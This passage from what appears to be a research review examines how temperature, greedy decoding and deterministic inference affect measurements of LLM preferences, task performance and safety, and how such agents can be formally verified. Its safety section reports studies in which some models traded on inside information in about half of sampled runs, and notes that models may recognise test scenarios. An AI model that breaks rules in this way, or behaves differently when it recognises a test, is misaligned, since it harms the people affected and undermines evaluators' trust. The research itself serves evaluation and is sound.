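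They also compared the effects of context and temperature directly, using Llama-3.3-70B's rankings of countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did so in 8 of 150, about as many as chance would produce. Setting this model's temperature to zero would therefore have removed almost none of the variation that makes its preferences hard to state.

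A good fit within one kind of question is still easy to obtain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models that predicted 94 percent of held-out choices on average, but it also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave, but found no evidence that those preferences affected performance on complex agentic tasks. *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve and elsewhere, also found that preferences were unstable. Most models divided money equally in allocation games, with a stronger aversion to inequality than people usually show, but became more selfish when the social context was hidden.

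The preferences a model appears to have also depend on how it is asked. According to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), utilities estimated from choices with uncertain outcomes describe a model's later actions much better than its stated preferences do. Numerical answers can be inconsistent even when they concern somebody else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for judgements such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight or an apartment, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

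Evidence from inside the models gives more support to the idea that they have something like preferences. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activations, and the predictions were better for larger models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a direction in the activations of each of two models that tracks which tasks the model chooses, even as prompts and assigned personas change those choices. If this holds up, a model may use the same mechanism to rank options across contexts, even though the ranking changes.

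### How much of the error is random?

If a model's failures came mostly from a wrong goal, they should be consistent, and if they came mostly from noise, they should vary from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by running a model at least 30 times on each question and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a model's code passes a test in 60 percent of runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.6, so bias² is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6.

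In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Runs with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent than shorter runs on the same question, with similar accuracy, so the rise isn't fully explained by harder questions taking longer. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were more random, though this pattern was less clear.

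Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps towards a function's minimum. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. This suggests that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. From this and their other results, they expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

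That prediction goes further than the measurements. The tasks had known correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were not seriously wrong for them. They warn that bias could come to dominate where the objective is wrong. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the error rate. For a single pass-or-fail test, it equals the pass rate, as in the example above, so a model whose pass rate improves from 60 to 90 percent becomes "more incoherent". This effect can't explain why longer runs on the same question were more incoherent, since their accuracy was about the same.

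Averaging answers over several runs reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged. An agent can't average over attempts when it has already acted, for example by sending a refund. Greedy decoding eliminates the variance from sampling in a single run, but any error that remains on a question becomes bias. A model that answered every question wrong, with no pattern across questions, would then count as perfectly coherent.

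## Does greedy decoding show what the model prefers?

Greedy decoding removes the variation between runs that comes from sampling, but it doesn't necessarily produce the model's most likely answer. Choosing the most likely token at each step can lead to an answer that the model gives in only a minority of samples.

### How the likeliest first word can lead to a minority answer

Suppose a customer asks the support agent for a refund. At T = 1, the agent begins its reply with "Unfortunately" with probability 0.4, "Yes" with probability 0.3 and "Certainly" with probability 0.3. Every reply that begins with "Unfortunately" refuses the refund, and all the others grant it. The agent therefore grants the refund in 60 percent of samples but always refuses under greedy decoding.

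| Temperature | Refuses | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The decoder applies the temperature to one token at a time, so lowering the temperature favours the most likely first word. If the decoder applied it to whole answers instead, lowering it would make the majority decision more common, and at T = 0.5 the agent would grant 69 percent of refunds.

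The greedy answer here depends on how many different ways the agent begins a favourable reply, and it is hard to see how a preference about refunds could depend on that. If the agent had learned to begin every favourable reply with "Yes", that word would have a probability of 0.6 and greedy decoding would grant the refund, although the chance of a refund at T = 1 would be unchanged.

The greedy reply may not even be the most likely complete reply. Suppose a model's first word is "Unfortunately" with probability 0.4 and "Yes" with probability 0.3, so greedy decoding picks "Unfortunately". If "Unfortunately" leads to four equally likely reasons for refusing and "Yes" always leads to the same sentence, each refusal has a probability of only 0.1, while the "Yes" reply has a probability of 0.3.

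To get a deterministic policy that follows the majority, one can draw many samples with fixed seeds and take the most common answer. With 101 samples at T = 1, this policy grants the refund for about 98 percent of the possible sets of seeds. The majority answer may not be a preference either, but it is a better candidate than the refusal.

Greedy decoding returns the majority answer when the answer is a single token and no two tokens mean the same thing. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices between A and B, which are close to this case. But when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, several tokens can mean the same thing at every step, so greedy decoding may not return the majority answer.

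### Deterministic in meaning, random in wording

One measure of a model's consistency, called coalescence, ignores wording. To compute it, one sorts the possible outputs into groups with the same meaning and takes the probability of the most likely group:

C(T) = max over groups S of Σ p_T(y), summed over the outputs y in S

The support agent's coalescence is 0.6 at T = 1, falls to 0.5 at T = 0.42, and then rises to 1 under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.42 makes the agent's first word easier to predict but its decision harder to predict.

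A model with a coalescence of 1 always gives an answer with the same meaning, even if the wording varies. Its policy over actions is therefore deterministic, so a utility function over actions can single out that policy without any change to the temperature. A high coalescence doesn't mean the answer is right, since a model can be consistently wrong. Every model has a coalescence of 1 under greedy decoding, so coalescence is informative only at higher temperatures.

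The inventor of the measure tried it on Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, with a deliberately difficult prompt. The prompt included the claim that users who say France almost always mean Germany, along with instructions not to mention this and to begin every remark with a random one-word interjection. The model then had to name the capital of France in exactly one word. A first run collected 100 responses at each temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, but a ten-token limit cut off many answers. A second run allowed longer answers and doubled both the number of temperatures and the number of responses at each.

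"Berlin" was the most common answer at every temperature. It was least dominant near T = 0.25, where "Paris" peaked, and more dominant again around T = 1. Cooling the model from about T = 1 to T = 0.25 therefore made its answers less predictable, which supports the claim that coalescence can fall as the temperature falls. But the test isn't an example of greedy decoding giving a minority answer, because the greedy answer was also "Berlin".

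This is weak evidence about language models in general because it comes from one small model and one contrived prompt. The program also classified each answer by the first city name in it, so it would have counted "not Paris" as "Paris". With about 200 responses per temperature, sampling error alone can move a share near one half by several percentage points. The inventor had planned to compute the probabilities directly from the tree of possible tokens, which would have removed the sampling error.

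Researchers have developed better ways to group answers by meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) groups two answers together if a second language model judges that each implies the other. It then computes the semantic entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of samples in group c. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also uses each group's share as a measure of confidence in that meaning. The largest share is an estimate of coalescence.

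Entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. If a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and a second answer the other 40 percent, its coalescence is 0.6 and its semantic entropy is 0.67. If forty different answers share that 40 percent equally, the coalescence is still 0.6, but the entropy is about 2.1.

### A policy that misjudges its own later choices

The most likely action can be misleading about what the model prefers even when every action has only one wording. A model may favour an action because of a wrong assumption about what it will do afterwards. Karwowski and Douglas (2025) study a form of this problem, called predictor-policy incoherence, in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*.

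A problem arises when somebody turns a predictor into an agent by conditioning it on success. The model has learned what people do, and at each step it picks actions in proportion to how often they occur in records that end well. This favours actions that would be good if the people in those records made all the later choices. But the conditioned model will make those choices itself, and may make them much better than those people would.

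In the "mountain race" example, a runner first chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each trail forks later. One branch of the ridge trail leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. Both branches of the forest trail succeed with probability 3/4. Suppose the model has learned from runners who make every choice at random. Half of those who take the ridge succeed, compared with three quarters of those who take the forest, so 60 percent of successful runners took the forest. The model conditioned on success therefore chooses the forest with probability 0.6 and the ridge with probability 0.4.

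On the ridge, however, this model would always take the right branch, because nobody who took the other one succeeded, so the ridge is the better choice for this model. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, since its predictions about the runners it learned from are already exactly right.

Greedy decoding lowers the probability of success from 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85 under sampling to 0.75, because the greedy model always takes the forest. An observer who treated that choice as a preference would wrongly conclude that the model prefers safety, when the choice only reflects an inaccurate estimate of its own skill.

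The remedy is to retrain the model on its own actions and condition it on success again. In its new records, the model always succeeds on the ridge, so the probability of choosing the ridge rises to 0.47 after one round and 0.54 after two. After the second round, greedy decoding switches to the ridge as well. Karwowski and Douglas prove that expected reward never falls between rounds. The policies converge to an optimal one if the original model gave every action some probability in every state.

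They also prove that retraining has the same effect as lowering a temperature applied to the reward, rather than to the decoder, provided that actions have no random effects on the next state. In the race, conditioning k times gives the same policy as conditioning once with every success probability raised to the power k. As k grows, a success probability of 1 stays at 1 while 3/4 shrinks towards 0, so the model moves to the ridge. But lowering the decoder's temperature on the first conditioned model moves it to the forest. When actions do have random effects, retraining and lowering the reward's temperature can produce different policies, and the paper gives a three-state example.

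The paper's experiments cover only toy environments, so it is unclear how much this incoherence affects language models. Reinforcement learning should reduce it because the model trains on its own actions. But if the model samples at T = 1 during training, it learns early steps that work well when it also samples the later steps. Switching to greedy decoding changes those later steps, which could bring back a milder version of the same mismatch.

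### Task performance

Several developers advise against low temperatures for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models tells users not to use greedy decoding in Qwen3's thinking mode and recommends a temperature of 0.6. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting, and that Google plans for later generations to reject requests that set a temperature.

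Looping is the best-understood reason for this advice. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school math contest. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while the larger model that generated its training data looped in 4 percent. The small model also looped far more on hard problems than on easy ones.

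Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with a result that resembles the refund example. Suppose that at a certain kind of step, the training data contains a restatement of a known fact 30 percent of the time and a step that makes progress 70 percent of the time. There are five possible progress steps, each correct in a different situation, and the model can't distinguish the situations. Its best prediction then gives restating a probability of 0.3 and each of the five steps 0.14. Greedy decoding restates the fact, ends up in much the same position and restates it again. This doesn't show that the model prefers repetition in any useful sense, because it gives progress a total probability of 0.7, split among the five steps.

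Sampling stops the loop but doesn't correct what the model has learned, so small models still write longer responses than their teacher models at high temperatures. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap.

The effect of greedy decoding on performance varies widely. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports large losses for two small models on mathematics problems, and *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a moderate loss for a model whose weights were compressed to two bits each. *Scrouting* (2026) tested an agent that searches a code repository for the files relevant to a task. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), greedy decoding did better in one of two cases and slightly worse in the other.

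| Model and task | Greedy | Sampled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 13% | 32% (T = 0.6) | *Beyond Sharpening* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 62% | 73% (T = 0.6) | *Beyond Sharpening* |
| Code-search agent, finding the right files | 11% | 31% (T = 0.9) | *Scrouting* |
| Qwen3-32B with 2-bit weights, reasoning | 61% | 65% (T = 0.6) | *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* |
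| DeepSeek-R1 7B, logic puzzles | 95% | 97% (T = 0.6) | *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 67% | 60% (T = 0.6) | *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* |

Under greedy decoding, the code-search agent returned a result in only 21 percent of tasks, compared with 72 percent when the same weights were sampled at T = 0.9. The results it did return were somewhat better under greedy decoding. Somebody who saw only the greedy runs might wrongly conclude that the agent was cautious or couldn't do the task.

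Greedy decoding isn't always harmful. Its worst results come mostly from small or heavily compressed models, and stronger models seem less sensitive to temperature. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which asks models to write code for three-dimensional objects, found no clear difference in quality between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, though results were worst at 2.0. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), switching five models from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.7 changed the average benefit of step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems by less than one percentage point.

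### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model is a distribution over outputs, and that reducing it to one output per prompt hides its uncertainty, alternative lines of reasoning and rare dangerous responses. They distinguish three goals that people often lump together as determinism: identical output on every run, a stable distribution of outputs, and stable meaning. They would aim for the last two by default and keep identical output for debugging, regression tests and some kinds of training.

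The distinction is useful, but the paper's main experiments are weaker evidence for it than the paper suggests. In one, 17 models answered standard language-understanding questions and reworded versions of them. GPT-4o kept 87 to 93 percent of its original accuracy on the reworded questions when sampled, and 75 to 84 percent under greedy decoding. But the sampled figure comes from a majority vote over ten responses at T = 0.7, while the greedy figure comes from a single response. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of sampling from the benefit of voting, and a vote with fixed seeds would itself be deterministic. The result is evidence against treating the greedy answer as the model's best or most typical one, but weaker evidence against determinism itself.

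### Safety behaviour

Changing the temperature can also change whether an agent breaks the rules. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave seven models a published scenario in which an agent managing investments is tempted to trade on inside information. They ran each model 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5 percent of runs at temperature 0 and 53 percent at temperature 0.6. The first figure isn't exactly 0 or 100 percent because the output still varied at temperature 0. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 2 to about 30 percent. Mistral Small 3.2 traded illegally in 59 to 76 percent of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never traded illegally at any temperature, though they may have learned to recognise this scenario.

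DeepSeek would appear law-abiding in a test at temperature zero, while at an ordinary temperature it commits the offence about half the time. The greedy result correctly describes the greedy policy, but applying it to the sampled policy would be a serious mistake.

Refusals of harmful requests show a less pronounced pattern. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, the label differed between seeds for 7.8 percent of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Some of these differences arose because the labelling model occasionally gave different labels to identical responses.

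Full compliance was rarest at T = 1, at 3 percent. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent answers at that temperature, so the lower figure needn't mean that they were safer. Greedy results were easier to reproduce, but that doesn't show that the greedy decision is the one the model "really" makes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy run agreed with the majority of five in 98.7 percent of cases, compared with 90.3 percent at T = 1.

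Some behaviour hardly depends on temperature. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how readily two models adopt a majority's opinion and found almost the same curves at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A developer can't tell in advance which behaviours are this stable, so applying greedy results to a sampling model requires testing it with both greedy decoding and sampling.

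Libert and colleagues also question whether a model has a single underlying policy that any decoder could reveal. In their main experiment, they gave nine models three moral dilemmas at T = 0.7, each in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts. In the most extreme case, rewording changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points. They consider two explanations. The model may have a stable policy that surface features of the prompt partly obscure, or it may have no such policy, and the dependence on wording is simply how it chooses.

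The data fit both explanations. If the first is right, a greedy answer is one noisy measurement of the policy, and an observer would learn more by combining samples across many wordings. If the second is right, there is no hidden preference to recover, and an observer can describe only what the model does with a particular prompt and settings.

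## What can be proved about a language model that has been made deterministic?

A proof about what a model does with a particular prompt and settings makes sense only if the prompt and settings determine the output. Hydari and Iqbal's proof that two copies of a model with the same seed generate the same text assumes that identical texts give identical logits. Servers that handle many requests at once usually violate that assumption, even at temperature zero.

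### Why answers vary at temperature zero

To compute a logit, a computer adds up thousands of numbers and rounds as it goes, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still change the result. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums.

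A language model can give different results for the same input because the order of the additions changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Many people attribute the differences to parts of the graphics chip finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this doesn't happen when a language model runs. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one chip, gives the same result to the last bit.

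*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, some of the chip's processors would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the sum between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four requests, every processor has work, and each one adds a + b + c + d from left to right. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

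If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers. But a customer sees only one of those requests, and the others are effectively random to that customer. Since the customer's text alone doesn't determine the next token, the policy is still slightly stochastic at temperature zero.

Rounding errors are small, so greedy decoding picks a different token only where two tokens are nearly tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to each prompt typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs diverged almost at once, because each token depends on the ones before it.

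Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and later near-ties split them further. That difference in wording doesn't matter, but a near-tie between two tool calls would make an agent act differently depending on how busy the server was.

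### Getting exactly the same logits

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the routines that add numbers so that they use the same order for every batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, however, the routines increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better routine for one of the steps.

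Later work reduced the slowdown. SGLang is an open-source program for running language models on servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with 62 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's version. LMSYS still recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing experiments.

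The slower routines affect every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests on SGLang, one of which required determinism, and total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911. It generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks, in which the additions always happen in the same order. If a recomputed token differs from the original, LLM-42 keeps the recomputed one, discards everything after it and continues from there. Only requests that require determinism are checked this way. When every request required it, LLM-42 had to regenerate about 11 percent of the tokens on the worst workload.

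CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, leaves most of the standard routines unchanged and keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each new prompt by itself, then generates the answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. On the workloads they tested, this produced 15 to 324 percent more output than batch-invariant routines. With only one real request, however, CoRun was slower than those routines once the batch had more than 64 places.

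Zhao and colleagues prove that an answer from CoRun doesn't depend on the other requests. The prompt runs alone, so the model starts from the same numbers every time. Each later step uses the same batch size, so the additions happen in the same order and produce the same logits and the same token. The result supplies the assumption that Hydari and Iqbal needed. The proof assumes that the routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size, which most standard routines do.

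A deterministic mode can work for one model and fail for another. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, a similar program. They compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and how much of a prompt it had already processed. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations produced identical logits every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test. A mismatch doesn't always change a token, but it means nobody can rely on the outputs being equal.

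Vosti, the system built by Qin and colleagues, comes with a computer-checked proof that the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler give the same logits. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work as intended, and it applies to one model in one configuration, so a different chip could still produce different logits. Qin and colleagues also point out that determinism does not make the logits correct, since an engine whose logits were always zero would be deterministic.

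### Repeatable sampling

These methods also work above temperature zero. SGLang lets users set a seed for each request. It uses the seed to compute a noise value for each token, adds the noise to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Repeating a request with the same seed therefore gives the same choice. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so, as in a random utility model, the choices across many seeds follow exactly the usual softmax probabilities.

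Suppose the support agent's logits are 2 for looking up the order, 1 for escalating and 0 for asking for details. If a seed gives noise values of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, the totals at T = 1 are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3. With this seed the agent escalates every time it receives this text, although it would look up the order under most other seeds.

CoRun ties the random number generator to the request rather than to its position in the batch, so a request gets the same random draws in any position. Zhao and colleagues tested this at a temperature of 0.6 with 32 prompts on each of three large models. Every answer was the same whether the prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32.

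A low temperature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for determinism:

| Setting | Ordinary shared server | Server with reproducible logits |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | Can vary with other traffic | Same output every time |
| T = 0.6, fixed seed | Can vary with other traffic | Same output every time |
| T = 0.6, new seed for each run | Varies | Varies |

### What commercial services allow

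Users of the strongest commercial models often can't choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they turn the model's reasoning off, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Token probabilities are also unavailable while reasoning is on, so developers can't use them to work out what greedy decoding would have chosen. The guide doesn't mention a seed.

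Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave out the temperature and two related settings, because some values cause an error. It doesn't list a seed among the sampling settings. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says the temperature must be 1.0 or unset.

So outsiders can't set the temperature of these models to zero, as the proposal requires. They would need a smaller commercial model that still accepts the setting, or a model whose weights they can run themselves. Only the second option also lets them control the batch size, hardware and software.

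### From a deterministic agent to a Markov chain

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, show what somebody with that control can prove. They start with a Markov decision process, which is a formal description of an environment. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each one, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. The language model chooses the actions, as follows:

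1. A program turns the current state into a prompt, using a fixed template.
2. The model answers, and a parser turns the answer into an action. If the answer isn't a valid action, the parser can fall back on a default.
3. The program looks up which states this action can lead to, and with what probabilities.
4. It does the same for each new state, until there are no new ones.

The result covers only states that the agent can reach. Because the model has already made every choice, the remaining system is a Markov chain. Gross and colleagues pass this chain to Storm, a program that calculates the probability of ever reaching a given kind of state.

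The calculation amounts to solving a set of equations. Suppose the support agent always responds to a new complaint by looking up the order. The lookup returns the right order with probability 0.85, returns a wrong one with probability 0.05, and otherwise fails, in which case the agent tries again. A wrong order always leads to a wrong refund. If x is the probability that the agent ever issues a wrong refund, then

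x = 0.05 + 0.1x

and x is 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.056. This covers every possible run, including those with hundreds of failed lookups, and involves no sampling error.

The method queries the model for one action per state, so it works only if the model would return the same action every time that state is revisited. Gross and colleagues ensured this by fixing the seeds, so each proof applies to the policy with the seed used. A policy that samples its actions also turns the environment into a Markov chain, but to build that chain they would have needed the policy's action probabilities, which their software didn't provide.

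The experiments used five small open models in three environments. Frozen Lake is a four-by-four grid with four holes in the ice. The agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one, but it moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In the taxi environment, the agent has to avoid running out of fuel, and in the stock market environment, it has to avoid losing everything. The baseline is a small neural network trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

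| Policy | Falls through the ice | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained baseline | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, four of the five models did barely better than an agent moving at random, which would fall into a hole with a probability of about 0.99. Mistral's probability was zero, almost certainly because it answered "up" on every square of the top row. Under that policy, the agent bumps against the edge or slips left and right forever, so it never reaches the goal either. This is the only way to stay on four squares from the starting corner without ever risking a hole, and it produces exactly the 4 states and 10 transitions in Mistral's Markov chain.

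The proof is correct, but the property is too weak. Some of the zeros in the stock market may have a similar explanation, because a trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt. A better requirement would combine safety with progress, for example by also requiring that the agent reach the goal with at least a certain probability.

The taxi results show when a model checker is unnecessary. Most of those chains have 11 states and 11 transitions, so each state leads either to exactly one other state or back to itself. With a deterministic policy and no randomness in the environment, there is only one possible run, and watching it until a state repeats gives the same answer as Storm. The ice environment is random, so a single run there would prove very little.

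### Verifying what a model writes

The language model doesn't have to be deterministic if the proof is about something it has written. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) asked two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, to write the weights of a small neural network that acts as the policy. The models received a formal description of the environment and the requirement, and wrote every weight as a number, without training runs.

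This is possible because small networks can express simple rules exactly. Let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If f is the amount of fuel, a whole number, then

relu(f − 3) − relu(f − 4)

is 1 when the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel and 0 when it has less. Two neurons are enough for this test, and further neurons can combine several such tests into a rule for when to refuel.

Both models ran on a cloud service at temperature zero. Such services don't guarantee determinism even at that setting, so Gross repeated each experiment three times with different seeds. The variation didn't affect the proofs, because once a network exists, its weights stay fixed and it always picks the action with the highest output. Storm can therefore check it like any other deterministic policy.

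In all 18 runs across three environments, the first network the model produced was optimal for the requirement. On Frozen Lake, the networks reached the goal with a probability of 0.822, the highest possible. The trained baseline from 2025, which fell into a hole with a probability of 0.18, was therefore also close to optimal. The models in the later study were far more capable, so the results don't show that having a model write a policy works better than having it act as one.

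Gross then required a taxi to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that did this with probability 1. In one run, the first network already satisfied the requirement, although it picked an optimal action in only 38 percent of the states. Gross showed the language model a list of the network's mistakes, and the revised network picked an optimal action in 98.4 percent of the states but satisfied the requirement with probability 0. The first network's mistakes had been in situations that the taxi never got into, while the revised network made a mistake in one that it did. The failure showed up in Storm's result, and one more revision fixed it.

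An ordinary test that counted correct actions would have ranked the worse network higher. But a proof covers only the requirement that was checked, so proving that the taxi completes two jobs doesn't establish what it will do after the second. Gross gave a third job to six networks that completed two with certainty. Four completed the third with probability 1 and two with probability 0.

### Small worlds without memory

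Each of these proofs needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of everything that can happen. The largest environment in Gross's experiments has 16,496 states. For a game on a grid, the probabilities follow from the rules. For the support agent, somebody would have to estimate the probability of each possible customer message, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as those estimates.

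The agents also choose each action from the current state alone, whereas a language model in a real conversation reads everything that came before. One can treat the whole transcript as the state, but then the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a customer sends ten messages and each is one of only 100 standard sentences, there are 10²⁰ possible conversations. A deterministic model has to answer only once in each state, but determinism doesn't reduce the number of states. Even on Frozen Lake, building and checking the 17-state chain took more than four hours with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before each move.

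The proof applies only to the prompt template, model, seed, parser, hardware and software that produced the answers. An agent verified on a laptop may follow a slightly different policy on a shared server. If two actions are nearly tied, rounding differences could change the agent's choice and invalidate the proof.

### The same request in other words

Rewording a prompt usually changes the logits far more than rounding does. If rounding alone can turn "Queens, New York" into "New York City", a synonym can also change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied. Some of the rewordings Libert and colleagues tried had far larger effects.

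Greedy decoding amplifies small effects of this kind. Suppose the logit for granting a refund is 0.04 above the logit for refusing it under one wording, and 0.04 below under another. A model that samples at T = 1 grants the refund 51 percent of the time under the first wording and 49 percent under the second, a difference customers hardly notice. Under greedy decoding, the model always grants the refund under the first wording and never under the second. The policy is still deterministic, since a customer who asks again in the same words gets the same answer.

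One run of a deterministic model therefore proves only what it does with that exact input. If a request contains twenty words that each have one good synonym, there are about a million ways to phrase it. Testing a thousand of them at random without a failure bounds the failure rate at about 0.3 percent, the same bound as a thousand clean runs of a sampling model on a single wording. As many as 3,000 wordings could still fail, so determinism has only moved the uncertainty from the runs to the inputs. It also helps attackers, because a wording that causes a failure once will cause it every time.

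More capable models may follow instructions better without becoming less sensitive to other text in their context. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at following long instructions but may also be more sensitive to information in its context. Unclear guidance in a file the model reads while working can make it stop early, and OpenAI strongly recommends checking such files.

On Frozen Lake, this problem doesn't arise while the agent is running. Every prompt follows the same template and differs only in the number of the current square, so the model checker can go through every input the agent could receive. This is close to the tightly restricted starting point Nottingham proposed, but widening the range of inputs is hard. A new version of the template requires a new proof, and once customers can write to the agent in their own words, there are far too many possible prompts to check one at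 a time.

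## Do theorems about capable agents still hold when the agent randomises?

Checking an agent one prompt at a time stops being practical once customers write in their own words. Some theorems avoid this problem because they depend on how well an agent performs, whatever its weights or training. Under one family of theorems, an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned how its surroundings work. Under another, agents with goals tend to keep their options open. The original versions cover deterministic or optimal agents, and a language model that samples its outputs is usually neither.

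### Goals that reveal what an agent knows

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider a deterministic agent that receives a goal and the history. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's success rate is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible rate, so δ bounds its shortfall. They prove that an observer can use the agent's choices alone to estimate the probability that any action in any state leads to any other state.

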